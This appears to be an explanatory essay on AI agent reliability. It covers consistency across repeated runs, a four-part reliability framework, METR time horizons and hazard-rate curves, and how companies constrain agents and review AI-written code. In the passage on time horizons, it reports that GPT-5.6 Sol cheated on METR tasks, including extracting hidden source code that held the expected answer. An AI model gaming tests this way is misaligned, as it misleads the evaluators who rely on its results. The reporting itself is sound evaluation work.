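*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each of its auditing tasks eight times. Its pass^8 and pass@8 figures give the share of tasks that each model passed always, sometimes and never:

| Model | Average success | Passed all eight runs | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 51% | 18% |
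| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 63% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its runs on average. If it had had a 69% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only 5% of tasks in all eight runs, but it passed far more than that. Even so, it passed some runs and failed others on more than four tasks in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same average as each other, but Astra, the newer model, passed more tasks at least once and fewer in every run. GLM-5.2 averaged only 29%, yet it passed 16% of tasks in every run, compared with 13% for Astra.

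On programming tasks the two leading models' ranking reversed, so neither is more consistent in general. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each engineering task, in code they had not seen before. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A team with good automatic tests could let Claude try several times and keep the version that works, while a team that has to use the first attempt might prefer Astra.

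Agents do much better on shorter and more familiar work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. Astra completed 40 tasks every time, failed five every time, and had mixed results on the other five. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Astra solved about 95% of short coding problems on each attempt and almost as many on all five attempts. The same paper ran an older model, GPT-5.4, 20 times on business workflows in which the agent's actions change stored records. GPT-5.4 completed 91% of the workflows at least once but only 31% every time.

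Succeeding in all five runs of a task is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% on that task. These tests can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they can't show that it is 99% or 99.9% reliable.

### Reliability in four parts

Repeating a task under the same conditions reveals only one kind of unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car safety.

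**Consistency** is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or in none, scores 1 for that task. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Over many runs, the erratic booking agent would score 0.64 and the steady one 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that didn't simply repeat the success rate. They also measure how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs.

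**Robustness** is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. The score is its success rate under those conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.75.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it has failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded from 0 to 1. The researchers score predictability as 1 minus the average squared difference between this confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the agent succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

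The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

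Researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, reading files and writing code, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers then reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and database field names.

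### What improved and what didn't

Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes remained low to modest, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both tests. Agents usually took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

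Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. When a recent model gives 80% confidence, it is more likely than an older one to be right about 80% of the time. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks can achieve this by giving every task 80% confidence, which doesn't help a manager decide which results to check. On GAIA, agents became no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest became worse. On the airline tasks they improved somewhat, but for most models, checking the results with the lowest confidence first was still hardly better than checking at random.

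Most agents handled failed tool calls and changed formats well. Rewording the requests caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Gupta found a similar weakness in an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 simple office and shopping tasks. Synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request raised its failures from 5 to 19 in 160 runs.

The newest agents also broke fewer rules. The most common violations involved money, such as refunding the wrong amount. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.96, which combines violations on 6.4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.6, between medium and high. An airline that gave the agent 1,000 equally difficult requests a day would see violations on about 64 of them. The model scored 0.83 for consistency of outcomes, which corresponds to mixed results on five to seven of the 26 tasks.

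The researchers miscalculated outcome consistency in an earlier preprint of the study, and readers spotted the mistake. Their blog post still gives the range from that version, 30% to 75%.

### How well the conclusion holds up

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. Two tests are a narrow basis for such a broad claim, and the airline test has only 26 tasks, so an 80% success rate on it would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points.

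The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24 and compared the results with and without them. Agents scored higher for success and predictability on the remaining tasks, because they were no longer penalised for being confident and right. Consistency didn't reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain why it was low.

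The study also used only one *scaffold* for each test. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, passes it their results and decides when to stop. A different scaffold might change the consistency scores. On *HAL*, Princeton University's public ranking of agents, the same research group reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another test with a newer scaffold, especially after the group corrected some marking errors by hand. The group then declared that test solved.

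Differences between runs can come from the test as well as the agent. GAIA agents use the live web, where a page may load on one run and not on the next. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase things differently each time. On the other hand, the researchers turned off random word choice in the models where this was possible, which probably made agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

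The weighting also affects the trend, because robustness makes up a third of the overall score and most models were already close to the maximum on two of its three parts, which left little room for improvement. The remaining part, coping with reworded instructions, still varied widely between models, and robustness on GAIA was one of the few scores that improved noticeably over the two years.

The high scores for coping with failed tools may reflect an easy test. The researchers say their program picked one call in five for a fault. According to the pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, and returned an error if every retry failed. That would happen for only about one fault in ten, so agents would have met an error on roughly 2% of calls.

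The finding about consistency is better supported than the one about the overall score. The researchers measured consistency directly, the finding held after they removed faulty tasks, and in the audit, models from late 2026 still gave mixed results on many tasks.

### Does capability bring reliability with it?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from success rate because two models with the same success rate can fail in different patterns. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its owner can find them and keep it away from them, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept in an appendix that a separate measure would be unnecessary for a model with perfect accuracy, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing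 harder ones.

The objection is partly right, because high enough accuracy does guarantee consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are spread, and one that succeeds on 99.9% must have at least 99%. But the agent has to reach that accuracy first. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in their blog post *New Paper* that agents working alone where mistakes are serious would need three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They don't think language-model agents are on course for that. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard as the last.

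Some evidence favours the objection more clearly. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of computer system failures, with three runs per case. Nearly all the benefit of replacing a model called Luna with a stronger one, Sol, was in consistency. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

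Claude Opus models showed a different pattern on Claw-Eval, a set of 300 tasks that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, ran three times each. On the 161 tasks that mostly involved office software such as email and calendars, the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 had these effects:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in all three runs | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Passed in some runs | 10.0% | 16.1% |
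| Passed in none | 19.2% | 8.7% |

Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.6 in every practical sense, yet it gave mixed results more often. Both patterns make sense if a model typically goes from never solving a task to solving it sometimes, and only later to solving it always. Luna could already solve most of the system failures sometimes, so a stronger model solved them reliably. Opus 4.8 began to solve tasks that Opus 4.6 could not, but it solved many of these only sometimes. As long as people keep giving agents harder tasks, agents will solve some of the new ones only sometimes.

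### When tools fail

Ye and colleagues tested agents against tool failures more severely than Rabanser and colleagues did. They made each call to a simulated service go wrong with a probability of up to 60%. When one did, the service returned an error message or responded a few seconds late, and the agent had to try again itself.

At the highest rate, pass@3 hardly changed, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best of the three models in the main experiment, with pass@3 falling from about 81% to 77% and pass^3 from about 71% to 57%. A company that tried its agent only once or twice while its servers were having trouble could easily miss this drop in consistency.

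Part of this contrast is arithmetic. If faults lower an agent's chance of success on a task from 95% to 85%, its pass@3 stays above 99%, but its pass^3 falls from 86% to 61%. A moderate drop in the success rate can therefore lower pass^3 sharply while barely changing pass@3, so the results don't show that faults damage consistency in some special way.

Some runs at high error rates probably also failed because of how Claw-Eval scores tasks, even though the agent did the rest of the work as well as at lower error rates. An agent passes a task with a score of at least 0.75, of which up to 0.2 is for recovering from tool errors. If no errors occur, it gets the 0.2 automatically and needs to complete only about 69% of the task's checklist. If it meets errors and recovers from none of them, it has to complete about 94%.

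Claw-Eval also casts doubt on the safety scores in the Princeton study, which used a language model to read the record of each run and look for violations. Ye and colleagues compared a similar language-model judge with fixed rules applied to the services' own logs. Across 14 models, the judge missed 37 of the 96 violations found with the rules. Agents in the Princeton study may therefore have committed more violations than it reports.

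Consistency is of little use if an agent makes the same mistake every time. In one Claw-Eval task, an email asks the agent to tell "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant, so running the task again would not have helped.

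### Making an unchanged model more consistent

Developers can sometimes make an agent more dependable without a new model, for example by letting the current one reason more before it acts. When Ye and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from low to high, its pass^3 on office tasks rose from 32% to 56%. The model also wrote 2.6 times as much text per task and made twice as many tool calls. The same change barely helped GPT-5.4, whose pass^3 stayed between 58% and 62%.

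Another way is to stop a run that seems to be going wrong. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined about 7,000 recorded runs in which 22 models attempted 108 office and computing tasks three times each. When a model solved a task at least once, it also failed at least once in 64% of cases. Lee, an independent researcher, compared the successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task:

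1. For each task, he listed the tools that most successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one he was studying.
2. He measured how closely each run kept to that list. Successful runs kept closer to it than failed ones, but the difference became clear only about three-quarters of the way through.
3. He found that after an agent used a tool that was not on the list, the chance that its next tool would also be off the list rose by 23 percentage points.

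Lee concluded that agents drift gradually off course. He estimated that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about three points across all runs, and use roughly a quarter more computing. He based this estimate on old recordings and didn't test the method on working agents. Straying may not be what causes the failures, since an agent may turn to unusual tools because a website has stopped responding, and then fail because of the website. In real use, a monitor would need a record of successful runs on similar tasks and would have to guess when a run was three-quarters finished.

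More elaborate scaffolds don't always make agents more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, letting agents investigate over many steps raised the share of cases they solved at least once by 10 to 11 percentage points over a single request to the same model, but about as many cases had mixed results across attempts. Gupta compared a simple scaffold with one that makes the model reflect on its mistakes. The simple scaffold recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a difference small enough to be chance. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested agents on reconstructing electronic circuits from experiments. When given guidance about what the circuit does, GPT-6 Astra passed 7 of 18 tasks in both of two runs, up from 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 6.

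The surest way to make an agent more reliable is to check its result and try again if it failed, as with the erratic booking agent. This requires a check that catches nearly every mistake and attempts that do no harm when they fail. A programmer can run a test suite on five versions of a program and keep only one that passes. But if an agent refunds the wrong customer, the money has already moved, and a second attempt may refund another wrong customer.

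## What do results by task length say about high reliability?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. If researchers knew exactly how success falls with length, they could use the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time to calculate the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. Most of the data for such estimates come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems.

METR expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. The agent itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

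1. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and software marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

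A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Half the time and four times in five

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost exactly the same rate. Growth has since become faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023, and takes these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

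| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

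The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Many of the human completion times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

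On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

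The speed of the trend is better established than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

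### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a very simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the idea of a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate stays the same throughout a task, the chance of success follows in three steps:

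1. Let h be the chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by human working time. The chance of getting through t minutes is S(t) = (1 − h)^t.
2. At the 50% horizon, T50, this chance is one half. So (1 − h)^T50 = 1/2, and 1 − h = 2^(−1/T50).
3. Putting this into the first formula gives S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent's chance of success falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays over time, so T50, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

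The horizon for a success rate p is the task length t at which S(t) = p, which is T50 × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth.

Ord thought this pattern would arise if a long task consists of many smaller ones and failing any of them ruins the whole. The pattern would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's data seemed to recover better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

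### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use when the hazard rate changes over time. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), where T50 is the 50% horizon. If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on.

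Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong, and he estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k had hardly changed over the years.

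A lower k improves the odds on long tasks and worsens them on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The recent horizons support the lower value. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and with k = 0.6 it should be 15%. For the six models that Metavert lists, the ratio ranges from 10% to 23%. However, METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements.

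These results don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Hamilton's analysis used the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, not when it failed. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard rate stays constant during every task, but its half-life is one hour on database work and 16 hours on web pages. With equal numbers of both, it succeeds on about 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate matching that figure would predict less than 1% success on 16-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 25% of them, and nearly all of those successes are web pages.

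OpenAI's own research work shows a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The second group is about twice as long, so with a constant hazard rate its success rate would have been about 21%. The tasks were certainly mixed, since agents succeeded on 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

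### The 99% horizon of a 16-hour agent

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes under a constant hazard rate, but about 50 seconds under the Weibull formula with k = 0.6. A manager who wanted to assign it ten-minute jobs without checking them would need to know which estimate is right.

METR's own curve gives a longer 99% horizon than the Weibull. It sets the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) equal to (t/T50)^b, where b controls how steep the curve is. These odds are 1 to 4 at 80% success and 1 to 99 at 99% success. If the curve has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull, b is about 0.73 and the 99% horizon is about 1 minute 50 seconds. Because b is larger than the Weibull's k, the predicted chance of failure falls faster as tasks get shorter. Halving a very short task cuts it by about 40% on METR's curve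 and 34% on the Weibull.

The difference can be much larger when each curve is fitted to the data separately. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was one twentieth of the value from METR's curve. At that ratio, METR's curve would give the 16-hour agent a 99% horizon of about 17 minutes. The 99% horizon also depends heavily on the AI model. From the horizons that Metavert lists, METR's formula gives about three minutes for Claude Mythos Preview and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was unusually short.

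The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that each formula fitted better for seven of the 14 language models he compared, and that METR's had a slight advantage overall. The curves are almost identical between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is. He estimated that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for similar reasons. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the marking software wrongly rejects every answer to one task in 50, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%.

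Neither formula is very reliable for short tasks. With k = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than a second, which is absurd. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. A small improvement could therefore move an agent's 99% horizon from two minutes to nearly half an hour without much changing its performance on longer tasks.

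### A delay or a wall?

A 99% horizon of a minute or two may mean a longer wait for high reliability rather than a severe barrier to it. Ord showed that if a developer cuts the hazard rate by some factor throughout a task, the horizon for every success rate grows by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. If all the horizons keep doubling together, the 99% horizon will eventually reach any length that the 50% horizon has reached.

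The wait depends on how many doublings separate the two. Under a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or about 6.1 doublings behind. At 129 days each, that is 2.2 years. The same calculation for the other curves gives:

| Curve | 99% horizon now | Wait until it reaches 16 hours | Further wait for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 2.2 years | 14 months |
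| METR's formula, with the Weibull's 80% horizon | 1 minute 50 seconds | 3.2 years | 19 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 seconds | 3.6 years | 23 months |

Each nine after that adds about the same delay. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", and the Weibull estimate happens to be close to the roughly two years per nine that he recalled from Tesla.

The calculation assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which nobody has measured. METR expects it to, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. But raising success from 50% to 80% means cutting failures by a factor of 2.5, while reaching 99% means cutting them by a factor of 50. Even the 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow at the same rate. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. With the early Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon then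 grew by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by 2.7. The confidence intervals are too wide for either change to mean much.

The pattern would not hold if there were a *floor*, a share of failures that doesn't depend on task length. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in 50, however small the job. It would then fail too often to have a 99% horizon. Its developers could keep doubling its 50% horizon for years without changing that, because they would be reducing only the failures that depend on length. Hamilton thinks such a floor is likely, since even the best systems make random errors.

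The delays could also grow if the last failures come from a long tail of thousands of rare situations. Cutting those failures tenfold may then take 100 times as much data, and the 99% horizon would fall further and further behind. If progress slowed generally and the doubling time rose to a year, the delay for each added nine of reliability would grow from 14 months to more than three years.

The trend may also differ in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Even if each additional nine of reliability takes equally long in every field, some fields are starting from much shorter horizons.

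### Noticing and repairing mistakes

People often explain failures on long tasks by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. At 99.9% per step, it has a 90% chance. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

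This arithmetic assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. If the first agent fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing the task rises from 37% to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) observed that agents often had more trouble carrying out a sequence of actions than with single steps. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons of newer models mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

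An agent can fix a mistake only if something reveals it. A programming agent that misspells the name of a function will get an error message as soon as it runs the code. But if an agent copies the wrong phone number into a customer's record, the mistake goes unnoticed until somebody calls the number.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that required no planning. Each model had a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the researchers named words from the list, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

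Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The models then made more errors than they did after a correct record of the same length, so length alone couldn't explain the drop. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before it answered largely did.

So the hazard rate of the models that didn't reason first rose during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton found. The two results are compatible because Sinha and colleagues followed single runs of one repetitive task, while Hamilton compared success across many different tasks.

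### A million moves without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Their system used a small, cheap language model and made every move correctly.

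Each request gave the model the current position and the rule for finding the next move, and asked for only that move, so the model never had to remember the whole game. The system threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then moved the disc.

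Suppose the model chooses the wrong move one time in 500. Without voting, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the game. If the votes are independent and every wrong vote is for the same move, the chance that the wrong move gets three votes ahead first is about (1/499)^3, or eight in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is less than 1%.

Voting works only if the model is usually right at every step. If it chooses the wrong move 60% of the time in one position, voting raises the chance of a mistake there to 77%. Butler and Finelli saw the same weakness in having several teams write the same program, since some inputs are hard for every team. The system also has to collect the votes before it acts, which is easy when the action is moving a disc but not when it is phoning a supplier.

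More importantly, the researchers already knew how to solve the puzzle. They could divide it into a million small decisions in advance, describe the whole situation in a few lines at each step, and recognise when two answers were the same. METR chooses tasks that can't easily be divided into independent parts. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Nobody can list the steps of that job beforehand. Two good programmers may also propose different repairs that both work, so counting matching answers wouldn't show which repair to trust.

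## What happens when agents are given real work?

Companies that use agents for real work mostly let them take only a few steps without supervision, which makes mistakes easier for a person to find. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with an agent in use or on trial and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

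### How builders limit agents

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the engineers had set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps doctors get approval from health insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't add a fourth task or change the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, where mistakes can't reach the real system.

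Builders also restrict what an agent can change. One company's agent for investigating faults in its live systems can read data but not alter anything, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. About half of the surveyed systems mainly serve their own company's employees. Colleagues can step in quickly when something goes wrong, and a wrong answer harms an employee less than it would a customer.

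Of the 31 builders who described their methods, 74% also relied on people to check the output. Some teams have a second language model score each answer, then send an expert the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is important because a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it has failed.

These agents can be worth having despite the restrictions. Two-thirds of builders could accept a wait of minutes or longer for an answer, and some teams said even a slow agent was ten times as fast as the people who used to do the job.

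Pan and colleagues collected builders' answers between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Builders may allow longer runs now that models are better. The study left out abandoned projects, so it shows how builders make agents dependable enough to use but not how often they fail to. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of builders, while 17% chose compliance with rules.

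### Why programming came first

Programmers give agents more freedom than most other workers do. Agents were already good at writing code, and programmers had set up three safeguards long before agents arrived, because human programmers make mistakes too.

*Tests* are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for a shop's checkout might buy two items at £5 with a 10% discount and confirm that the total is £9. An agent can run hundreds of tests in a few minutes and correct its own work before anyone sees it. Pan and colleagues note that most other agents don't get feedback this quickly. The insurance agent's builders may learn of a mistake only when an insurer delays a patient's approval.

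*Version control* records each change to the code as a *commit*, so that programmers can reverse any change that turns out to be wrong. A programmer or agent works on a separate copy of the code and then submits a *pull request*, asking for permission to add the new commits to the main version.

The pull request then goes through *review*, in which another programmer reads it, asks for corrections and decides whether to accept it. Customers usually get the new code later, when the company packages the main version into a *release*.

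Together, tests and review can make an unreliable author fairly dependable. Suppose that one change in 50 contains a serious fault, that tests catch 80% of those faults, and that a careful reviewer catches half of the rest. One change in 500 would then reach customers with a serious fault. Without the reviewer, it would be one in 250.

### Twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

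The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Pull requests had also become larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

AI was probably responsible for only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Other methods gave smaller average effects, down to about 14%, and developers chose when to start, which could bias the estimates. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). Older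 code often depends on unrecorded decisions that an agent can't look up.

The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### Who reads the code?

The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the company turned to AI reviewers:

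| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle, about 110 had no human review. It now handles about 3,100 in the same time, and about 990 of them have no human review, nine times as many as before.

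The company has seen little sign of damage so far. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on customer complaints, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. Rare faults can also take years to appear, so stable figures over a few months can't rule them out.

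AI reviewers may be good enough for most of this work, but they can make the same mistakes as the author, particularly if the same model does both jobs. A model that gets a bank's rule for rounding interest payments wrong may write the wrong formula and then approve it. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens at the company.

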